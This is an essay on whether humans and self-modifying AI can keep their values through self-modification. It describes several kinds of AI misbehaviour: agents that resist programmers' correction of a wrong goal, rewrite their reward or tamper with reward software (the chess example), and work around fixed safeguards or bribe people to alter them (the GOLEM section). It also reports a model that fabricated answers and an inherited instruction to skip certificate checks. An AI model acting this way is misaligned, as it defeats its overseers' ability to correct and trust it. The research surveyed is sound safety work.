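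History is a weaker precedent than it looks, partly because emulations' values could change much faster. If each generation's values moved one step in a random direction, values after 100 generations would typically be about ten times as far from ours as our children's are. For biological humans, 100 generations take about 2,500 years. Emulations running a thousand times faster than human brains could have the same amount of experience in two and a half years, so their human originals would still be alive and affected by the result.

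When values drifted in the past, people's emotions also stayed much the same. Foragers and farmers disagreed about rank and marriage, but both loved their children, feared strangers and felt ashamed when others caught them cheating. These shared feelings limited how far a culture's values could drift. Editing the emotions themselves would remove that limit.

### Why some criterion is needed

Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that values cannot stay exactly as they are. In *Changing Emotions*, he doubts that anyone would still want to be eating chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. But he thinks that replacing our emotions at random would leave us "wanting to do what is prime, instead of what's right." A mind could care about prime numbers as sincerely as we care about fairness, and feel no loss.

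Some invented numbers show why random replacement is a poor bet. Suppose the woman has ten basic concerns, and a random substitute for each has a one in five chance of being something she would now be glad to care about. If she replaces all ten independently, the chance that she would be glad of every substitute is about one in ten million. She might tolerate one or two bad substitutes, but concerns also depend on each other. For example, courage without any concern for other people could be worse than having neither.

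Hanson could fairly answer that cultural change is not random either, since competition favors values that help people work, trade and raise children. But the woman has no particular reason to accept competitive success as the criterion for her values, because competition might favor a successor who never stopped working over one who visited her brother.

Later generations' approval can't be the test of whether values have improved either. Most people today rightly think that abolishing slavery was an improvement, but people whose values had become terrible would probably approve of their own history too. Tobia's participants had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because they had to judge improvement by the values they already held. Giving earlier generations a veto would be no better, since many slaveholders would have used it to block abolition.

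One possible test is whether a change follows from something the person already cares about. Some people turned against slavery after hearing what enslaved people suffered, because they already thought suffering mattered. The woman could apply this test to the reverse of pain. She already wants to recover well from injuries, so she can see the point of being able to feel that she is healing.

Refusing every emotional change would not keep the woman's values safe either. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that emotions are part of a larger system, so leaving them alone while enlarging the intellect and transforming the surroundings protects nothing of value. Her love for her brother might stay unchanged while she comes to think so much faster than he does that an hour of his conversation feels like a month.

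## The case that an agent with explicit goals will keep them

The woman with the brain editor can judge an edit only by the values she has now. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that judging changes this way will lead most rational agents to protect their goals. He had in mind an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The agent prefers actions that lead to higher scores, and it judges a change to its goals like any other action. A successor with different goals would work toward outcomes that usually score worse by the present rule, so the agent declines the change.

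Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist reprogrammed it to enjoy burning them, it would be content. But the agent now cares about books, not about its later contentment, so it has good reason to keep the arsonist away. For the same reason, Gandhi, in another thought experiment, refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer.

This argument doesn't limit how far the agent can change in other ways. It could replace its memory, senses and methods of reasoning, and would have reason to if the new ones served its goals better. It also doesn't need to remain the same individual. A separate machine with the same utility function would serve its goals just as well as a later version of itself, so the argument supports the preservation of the agent's values but not its survival.

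Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete a part of its utility function that almost never affects its choices. One that expects to meet thieves might make itself vengeful to deter them. In both cases, the change serves the agent's present goals.

The argument applies less well to the woman, because she has no utility function. Her concern for her brother consists of memories, feelings and habits that sometimes conflict, and she may wish that some of her desires were different, as many smokers do. She can resolve to put her brother's welfare above her own later satisfaction, but nothing in her brain guarantees that she will judge every edit that way.

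### Three ways to judge a future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and shows that it fails for some agents. In the paper's model, the agent chooses at every step both what to do in the world and its utility function for the next step. One example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the top score of 1.

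Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it values the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for how the modification will change its later choices.

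Suppose the program now wins 60 percent of its games. After the rewrite it would win only 5 percent, because it would no longer rank any move above another.

| Agent | Score for keeping its goal | Score for rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps its goal |

In the worst case, the hedonistic agent ends up caring only about staying switched on so it can keep getting perfect scores. The ignorant agent doesn't want to change its goal, but it might do so by accident or damage its own circuits, because it sees no harm in either. Designers who treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build an ignorant one.

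Everitt and colleagues proved that every modification the realistic agent makes is harmless by its original utility function. Suppose the agent is acting as well as possible by that function. If it chose a successor that would act less well in even one situation that could come next, its expected utility would fall, so it would not be acting as well as possible. It must therefore choose a successor that acts equally well, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choice. A later version might still have bad plans for situations that can never arise, but those plans would do no harm.

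Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. The woman would fail this test if, like the hedonistic agent, she chose edits by asking how satisfied she would be afterward, since an edit that removed her love for her brother might leave her very satisfied. She has to ask how her brother would fare. A realistic Gandhi would also work out, before taking the first pill, how many more he was likely to accept afterward.

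Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If programmers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they want it to learn gradually what people value, it may turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning, because its present values are better served if they don't change. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might tamper with the chessboard software to receive the reward without winning.

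### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem assumes an agent that always takes the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short of this. The agents can earn between 0 and 1 point at each step, and they discount future points. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a point at the next step is worth 0.9 points now and a point two steps away is worth 0.81, so earning a full point at every step forever would give a discounted total of 10.

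Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it works and nothing when it is idle, and tolerates plans that fall short of the best possible total by up to 0.01. It adopts a plan in which its successive versions work for the first 66 steps and every version after that is idle forever. The agent adopts this plan because rewards that far away count for so little at the start that losing them all lowers the total by less than 0.01 points.

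| Step | Future value lost, out of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0096 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 10 |

By step 67 the agent is worthless by its original standard, though it never broke its own rule. An agent that could not modify itself would have to stay within 0.01 points of the best total in every situation it reached, including at step 67. In general, if the tolerance is ε and the discount factor is γ, the loss after t steps can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible loss.

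Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Suppose an agent always chooses the action its utility function ranks highest, but that function is wrong by up to 0.01 points at every step. The agent can lose at most 0.2 points out of 10, and this limit is the same at step 67 as at step 1. Because it optimizes perfectly, it passes its slightly wrong goals on to its successors without making them worse. Tětek and colleagues found the same for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the world, although these agents can lose more from the start.

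The exponential loss is a worst case, and few real agents would happen to choose the plan in the example. The loss also depends on the agent's impatience. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same proportional tolerance, the agent would work for nearly 690 steps before stopping. But people discount the future too. The woman might approve an edit that is excellent for the next ten years and disastrous in the following century, because she gives that century almost no weight.

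### A billion upgrades

An agent that improves itself many times needs each step to be extremely reliable if it is to keep its goals. Suppose it makes a billion upgrades, and each has the same independent chance p of corrupting its goals. The chance that its goals survive them all is (1 − p) to the power of a billion. For this to be 90 percent, p has to be about one in ten billion. If p were one in a billion, the chance would be only 37 percent, and if it were one in a million, the agent's goals would almost certainly be corrupted.

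Nobody could establish such a low failure rate just by testing upgrades and counting the failures. To be 95 percent confident of it, testers would need almost 30 billion trials with no failures. A long run of successful upgrades is more likely if the upgrades share most of their risk. If they all depend on one method of checking, and there is a 10 percent chance that the method is unsound, there could be a 90 percent chance that all billion go well.

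Mathematical proof is an obvious candidate for such a method, because a valid proof doesn't become less reliable when an agent uses it again. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-rewriting program in which one part solves problems while another searches for proofs that a rewrite is worthwhile. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, environment, initial state and utility function. The program may replace any of its own software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for something better.

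If the axioms behind such a proof misdescribe the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. A logical problem also arises when the new version will rely on proofs of its own.

### Löb's theorem

If the woman could predict every decision her cleverer successor would make, she would already be as clever as her successor. The same is true of a machine, so it has to approve a successor for general reasons, without working out each choice the successor will make. In a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called such reasoning "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

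Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent knows that whenever the successor acts, T will have proved the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the agent also needs the principle that whatever T proves is true.

T can't prove this principle about itself unless it is inconsistent. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which says that for any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T already proves P. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1." By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

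Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before, which is an odd result for self-improvement. If the agent starts with a series of 100 progressively weaker systems, its descendants will run out after about 100 upgrades, far short of a billion.

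Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to make the line of descendants longer or even endless, though each had a drawback. In one, the agent leaves the height of the ladder unspecified, so its descendants can keep stepping down without reaching a known bottom. But the agent can then prove only that things will go well for some unspecified number of steps.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose it has to press a button at some point, no matter when. It proves that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, so it leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox, and any solution to the original problem has to avoid it.

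A later approach uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It can trust its later probabilities in a limited sense. If it predicts that it will later give a statement a high probability, it tends to give that statement a high probability now. This avoids the contradiction, but the procedure is far too slow to run in practice, and it does not choose actions or design successors.

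Working systems avoid the difficulty by not requiring proof. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which introduced a self-improving coding agent, calls Schmidhuber's requirement impractical. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the system instead keeps an archive of self-modified agents and evaluates them on benchmark tasks. Such tests can find useful improvements but can't establish a failure rate of one in ten billion.

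### A design with a fixed core

Ben Goertzel, who suggested that a smoothly growing mind could follow its own growth, also designed a system to keep its goals while everything else improved. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, gave an informal argument that it might succeed. The name stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, and a later paper, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), describes how the parts fit together:

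- The Operating Program controls what the system does in the world.
- The Searcher looks for better programs.
- The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system ran a given program.
- The Goal Evaluator scores each possible future by how well it fulfills the goal.
- The Historical Repository stores a record of the past, which a Memory Manager maintains.
- The Tester checks each proposed Predictor by seeing how well it would have predicted events in that record.
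- The Metaprogram installs whichever Operating Program has the best chance of achieving the goal.

The Operating Program, Searcher, Predictor and Memory Manager can all change, while the Goal Evaluator, Tester, Metaprogram and repository structure can stay fixed. However strange the Operating Program becomes, it has to satisfy the original goal to remain in use. Goertzel called this combination of unchanged goals and radically increasing intelligence "steadfastness".

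The design needs an accurate Predictor, and the Tester can judge one only by its past predictions. A Predictor that has been accurate for ordinary programs may be inaccurate for one unlike any the system has run. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a software framework that Goertzel helped develop, adds tests before each update and the option of returning to the previous version. These measures help if the harm is detected in time and the new program doesn't prevent the return. The Goal Evaluator must also keep recognizing what its goal refers to as the rest of the system acquires new concepts.

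GOLEM also depends on its fixed parts staying fixed, much as the woman's limits depend on a friend her later self cannot persuade. Goertzel himself came to doubt that this kind of protection would hold. In 2024, he wrote that he expected advanced systems to work around their unchangeable parts, or to persuade or bribe someone to change them.

### Making each change smaller than the last

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed that the system should itself want its goals to settle down. Besides its ordinary goals, it would have a "metagoal" of changing them less and less. If G(t) stands for its goals at time t, and d measures how far apart two sets of goals are, the metagoal is:

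d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

Here N is a fixed interval and c is a number below 1. If c is 0.9, each change to the goals must be less than nine-tenths as large as the previous one, so the changes add up to less than ten times the first, however long the system runs. If c is 0.99, they could add up to almost a hundred times the first.

Goertzel bases his argument on the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a process that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. According to the theorem, repeating a contraction always leads to the same point, which the process leaves unchanged. If you spread a map of Finland on a floor in Helsinki, for example, exactly one point on the map lies directly above the place it represents. Goertzel applies a version of the theorem to the probabilities of a system's possible states, including its goals. He argues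 that the metagoal would make the system's development a contraction on average, so the system would settle into a stable pattern.

His argument assumes that average contraction, and he lists several ways it could fail. The system might spend too little effort on the metagoal, or its surroundings might push its goals apart faster than the metagoal could bring them together. Rare disasters might outweigh many quiet periods. The measure d might miss the differences that matter, or the system might gradually modify itself in ways that weaken the metagoal.

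Even if the assumption held, the theorem would not give the woman what she wants. Her values would eventually become stable, but they might not be the ones she began with, because a contraction leads to the same end from every starting point. Two versions of her mind, one that loved her brother and one that hated him, would end up with the same probable goals.

If each change were smaller than the last, but different minds did not have to converge, the woman's original values could influence where she ended up. But Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero. He thinks the metagoal would prevent unbounded drift, but it compares the system's goals only with recent ones, so small changes could add up unnoticed. The same could happen if technicians compared each stage of the woman's mind only with the one before.

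He also proposes letting goals evolve at a limited speed instead of fixing them. This might suit somebody who expects to outgrow some of her present values, but as with smooth growth, her values could still end up far from where they started. One version requires that the system stay within a bounded region of possible minds and that small changes in its past lead to only small changes in its future. A redesign that suddenly gave a mind new abilities could easily break the second condition.

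### Language models that revise themselves

Recent experiments let language models rewrite parts of themselves or their work, though none gave a model the freedom described in these theories. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models edited their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model was told to improve itself, in others it was told to make itself happier, and in the rest it was given no goal. Each model did three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54.

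Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped revising on their own in all 18 of their runs, often after one to three revisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to 101 revisions, and it still had not stopped.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in the first or last prompt in at least five of every model's nine runs, and they were usually there from the first revision. No model gave itself a value that favored deception, manipulation or seeking power. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four groups of value words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier prompt had included.

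The models rewrote only their prompts, not their underlying networks, so this is a mild test of goal preservation. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, so the shared values probably came from training.

Stroganov then checked whether the revisions had changed how the models answered. For a sample of revisions from the runs in which models were asked for improvements, each model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. A copy of the model, using the old prompt, judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers were shown in reverse order.

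| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o typically replaced about 30 percent of its prompt's distinct words at each revision, yet the judge found no reliable difference in its answers. GPT-5.1 kept most of its vocabulary, but its answers got worse more often than they got better. A prompt's wording was therefore a poor guide to what the model would do. The judge compared the quality of answers and did not measure honesty, so the models may have become more or less honest even though the word "honest" remained.

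The models were also poor judges of their own progress. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and found none in which a model considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. GPT-4o praised one new version as a remarkable evolution, although most of the changes were swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced." A realistic agent needs to predict how a modification will affect its later behavior, but these models often could not recognize the effect even after testing for it.

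Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift directly. They ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, through up to 20 cycles of improvement on each of 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. Their Goal Drift Index combined changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern, and they treated a score above 0.44 as a warning. They also checked whether the model broke rules such as the one against making things up.

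| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

All 170 violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, yet the drift index was only slightly higher for those tasks. The model fabricated something in 91 of the violations and was overconfident in 48. An index based partly on wording and structure will also rise when an answer changes for the better. The result supports checking specific rules as well as measuring overall change. The evidence about long-term stability is harder to use, because Sahoo and colleagues report in one place that 27.5 percent of tasks stabilized within the allowed cycles and in another that 91.5 percent did.

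In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that revise their own methods of improvement and found that evaluations of these methods focused more on gains in ability than on whether a system still obeyed its constraints. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which an unwanted change persisted. One agent improved another as the system practiced on tasks that used untrusted security certificates. The improving agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and kept writing insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

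## Whether old goals can be stated in a new mind's concepts

An agent can keep its utility function unchanged through every upgrade and still lose its goal. The function scores states of the world expressed in the agent's ontology, the set of concepts the agent uses to describe the world and state its goals. If an upgrade replaces those concepts, the function may not apply to any of the agent's new descriptions.

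Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) illustrates this with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, people and pets. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function still rewards collecting coins, but the new model contains only particles, so the function gets input it cannot process and the robot crashes. The crash does little harm, but a more flexible machine might treat some other arrangement of particles as the nearest thing to a coin and start collecting that.

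The term "ontological crisis" comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). One example in the paper is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

An agent could avoid the crisis by stating its goals in terms of its own sense data, which stay the same whatever it believes about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent might tamper with a signal that only stands in for them. The woman with the brain editor would have the same objection, because she wants her brother to be well, and reassuring phone calls would not be enough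 if he were ill.

### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from one model to another. His models have a fixed number of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The probability of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each observation depends only on the new state. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities, T(x), for each action x and a single table of observation probabilities, A.

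An agent may have utilities for the states of its old model but now believe a new one. De Blanc looks for a map from each new state to its counterpart in the old model. A new state can correspond partly to several old states, in which case its utility is the weighted average of theirs. For example, if a new state corresponds 70 percent to an old state with utility 10 and 30 percent to one with utility 0, its utility is 7.

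The hard part is choosing the map. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on how the models work, whatever labels their states have, and he wants nearly identical models to match almost one to one. He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly reverse the first. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. This detour should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly, and the old model should give nearly the right observations. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and reading each product from right to left, these conditions are:

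φ⁻¹ × T₀(x) × φ ≈ T₁(x)

A₀ × φ ≈ A₁

The same conditions apply in the opposite direction. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one assigns less probability to outcomes that are likely under the other. He chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch. This choice does not depend on utilities, so an agent cannot favor a translation because it makes the world look better.

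### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found the map below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old squares are worth 0, 10, 20 and 30.

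| New square | Old counterpart | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility under the other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Square 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Square 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | Square 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | Square 4 | 1 | 30 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which is what de Blanc thought most plausible.

The match is worse in the middle. An agent that steps right from the third of the five squares always reaches the fourth, but the detour through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 36 percent, with 50 percent for the fifth and 14 percent for the third. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the old model and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true at the two ends of the corridor, but the middle square translates back to itself only 28 percent of the time. The error does no harm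 here because the agent's goal concerns one end of the corridor.

### What the method leaves open

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones, and he left continuous quantities and time steps of different lengths to others. He also assumed that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, which is a serious limitation for a redesigned mind. The woman's old model doesn't predict what the reverse of pain will feel like, so nobody can check whether the two models agree about it.

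Averaging old utilities also means that no new state can be worth more than the best old one or less than the worst. If the reverse of pain turned out to be better than anything she had known, her translated values could not reflect that. This is reassuring if she wants to preserve her values, but frustrating if she hopes to discover new ones.

A new model may also include distinctions that the old one lacked. Suppose the woman's old model contains three states for her brother: well (worth 10), ill (4) and dead (0). Her new model adds a fourth, in which his body has died but a computer simulates his brain. If the simulation answers the phone and laughs at her jokes just as he would, the method will probably match it with "well" and value it at about 10. Someone who thinks uploading kills people would value it at 0. The woman's old utilities can't determine which value to use, because her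 old model had no way to distinguish her brother from something that behaves like him.

Two agents with identical predictions may have models whose states do not match. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studied whether all the models of one pattern of behavior share a common simplification, using models much like de Blanc's. For some quite simple patterns they do not. Whichever model is picked as the common simplification, at least one of the others can be mapped to it only with an error of at least 0.5, where the maximum is 1. These simplifications map each state to exactly one other, whereas de Blanc's maps can divide a state, so the result doesn't refute de Blanc's method.

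Cifuentes had more encouraging results for two restricted kinds of model. In one, the states are vectors that change by linear rules, and in the other, a state contains no predictive information beyond what past actions and observations reveal. Both have a simplest version for each pattern of behavior, and under certain conditions a small change in behavior changes that version only slightly. For the second kind, the two minds must make similar predictions after every possible history, even the most unlikely. If they differ sharply about what follows one very rare event, their simplest models may not match, even though their predictions almost always agree. This matters because some of the woman's strongest concerns are about emergencies that may never happen.

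Small translation errors add up slowly. In Cifuentes's basic framework, a hundred successive translations with an error of 0.001 each have a combined error of at most 0.1. But that limit applies to predictions one step ahead, and even a tiny error per step can eventually make long-range predictions completely different.

### How people recover or abandon a value

People have a version of the robot's problem. According to Dai, our everyday ontology consists of the self, other people and inanimate matter, and we treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. Physics has no such labels, but people who study it rarely stop caring about pain, because they keep their everyday ontology and consult physics only when they need it. One reader commented that learning apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Dai thinks keeping the everyday ontology in this way is a clever solution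 but doubts that it would still work in a future with many copies of one person, merged minds or unfamiliar architectures.

People have sometimes had to give up a part of their everyday ontology that they cared about deeply. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, an entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of someone who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of preferences. The novelist George Eliot did this after she lost her faith. In 1842, at 22, she refused to go to church with her father. She later told a friend that she found God inconceivable and immortality unbelievable, but duty absolute. She kept much of the concern for other people that her religion had taught her.

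Other goals disappear along with the beliefs they depend on. A midwife who thought unbaptized babies could not enter heaven had an urgent reason to baptize a dying newborn. If she stopped believing in souls, she might still perform the ceremony to comfort the parents, but nothing in her new worldview would correspond to getting the child into heaven.

Dai doubts that losing faith is a severe ontological crisis, since a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from a world of people and matter. A reader objected that someone whose only moral principle was to do what God wants would be left with no principles. Dai replied that hardly anyone is like that, and that most believers also care about other things and can fall back on those. This seems right about Eliot, but it makes her recovery a poor precedent for a mind that replaces all its basic concepts at once.

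Eliot's recovery may not have been correct either. Friedrich Nietzsche complained that she had given up the Christian God and had no right to keep Christian morality. Her confidence could not answer him, because it relied on the morality he disputed. Several translations would also have fitted the cases she already knew. Concern for souls could become concern for everything that can feel, for beings that can reason, or for every living human. She should help a sick neighbor under all three, but they differ on whether she should be concerned for a pig, a fetus or a patient who will never wake up. People have divided similarly over free will. One of Dai's readers pointed out that some people respond to physics by denying that we are physical systems, some redefine free will, and others give it up.

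Dai also thinks there may be no correct translation. Evolution assembled our everyday concepts from whatever worked, so we may have no principled way to restate our values in terms of physics. In that case, a person who feels that nothing matters anymore might not be mistaken.

Another reader thought that our values already refer to the real world. The world produces a person's picture of it, and her values judge that picture, so they indirectly judge the world. The woman could use this idea by keeping her old circuits as an interpreter, much as Yudkowsky's dual architecture would keep old circuits for old memories. Her new mind would present a situation to the old circuits and accept their judgment. This could work as long as the old circuits could interpret what the new mind presented.

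### Concepts that the world may force on any mind

Old goals would be easier to translate if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* sets out the hypothesis that, for most systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan separate the claim that many minds learn similar concepts from a particular mathematical account of what those concepts are. The distinction matters because a theorem can support the mathematical account without showing how actual minds learn.

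John Wentworth, who developed the hypothesis, and David Lorell have proved when one mind's concept must be available to another. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has concepts that fully explain how those parts are related. An agent can be sure that its concept is a function of the other agent's concepts only if that concept meets two conditions:

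- **Mediation:** once the agent knows the concept's value, neither part of the world gives it any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas is an example of what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent. Two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so an agent can find it by measuring either one. Once the agent knows the temperature, it can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

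Redundancy is necessary because the other agent might explain everything by the exact state of one portion of the gas. If the first agent's concept has to be recoverable from whatever the other agent uses, it has to be recoverable from that portion alone, and by the same argument from the other portion alone. Conversely, if each portion alone determines the temperature, any concept that explains the whole relation between the portions must contain the temperature too.

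The guarantee also holds approximately. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually give the same answer. An agent that thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can therefore work out Carol's answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

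Wentworth and Lorell do not claim that natural latents always exist, or that every useful concept is one. A concept can also be hard to find even when it is a function of another mind's concepts. The temperature of a gas is a function of the motions of all its particles, but a mind that tracked every particle might never have calculated it. Similarly, the woman's new mind could contain all the information in her old concept of loyalty but have no ready way to use it.

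Some of the supporting mathematics has needed repair. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, dealt with shared concepts whose exact value an observer cannot recover. For instance, temperature might explain both a foggy mirror and goose pimples, though an observer cannot work out the exact temperature from either. The post argued that wherever such a concept exists, there is also one that an observer can recover almost exactly, such as whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) credited Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding an error in a theorem the argument relied on, and proved a version that uses a different measure of approximation. A new proof of the main result followed in August 2026.

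Real minds use many overlapping concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses this by comparing different ways to divide a description of the world into parts. Harwood's *Condensation* (2026) explains that the theory builds on data compression, in which structure shared by several observations makes a shorter description possible. According to *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), the concepts of two models should match one to one if both models meet strict conditions. Under weaker conditions, a small group of concepts in one model determines each concept in the other. For example, if two biographers divided the same life into different chapters, a reader could reconstruct most of a chapter in one biography from two or three chapters in the other. The woman's single concept of loyalty might likewise correspond to a combination of several new concepts. The theory still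 lacks realistic examples, and its clearest illustration so far involves the totals of rolled dice.

Existing minds also provide evidence. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. Artificial neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and separately trained networks often represent things in similar ways. But all humans have nearly the same brain design, and most of these networks learned from text and pictures that humans made. Humans and these networks would therefore probably share many concepts even if many other concepts could also describe the world well.

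### Values that refer to human feelings

Temperature is an easy case because it has nothing to do with how anyone feels. Many human values concern pain, affection, shame or grief, and a mind with a different design may have none of these. Some people conclude that such a mind cannot keep those values. Dai's examples partly support this view, since we ordinarily treat pain and the self as basic things, and nobody knows exactly which patterns of particles they correspond to.

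Other people's feelings may still be partly visible in their behavior. Suppose the woman's brother is in pain half the time, and his face and voice each reveal this with 95 percent accuracy and independent errors. Each then leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about his pain. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that another mind's concepts would leave at most about 0.57 bits, more than half of the original 1 bit. If the accuracy were 99 percent, the limit would fall to 0.16 bits. Obvious pain is therefore much more likely to be a shared concept than pain that people hide.

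The brother's pain also remains part of the world after his sister changes. It happens in his brain, and a new mind could study that brain in detail and still want him not to suffer. But if she wants to keep feeling embarrassed when she lets people down, and the edit removes her capacity for embarrassment, that wish no longer refers to anything in her mind. The argument from feelings is therefore much stronger for what she wants to feel than for what she wants to happen to others.

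But a mind can have the right concept without caring. A skilled torturer, for example, understands pain very well. An agent with an explicit utility function could keep its goal if somebody connected the function to the right concept in its new model. The woman's concern for her brother consists partly of how she feels when he suffers, so her new mind would need something that still made her go to him, though it might be a different feeling.

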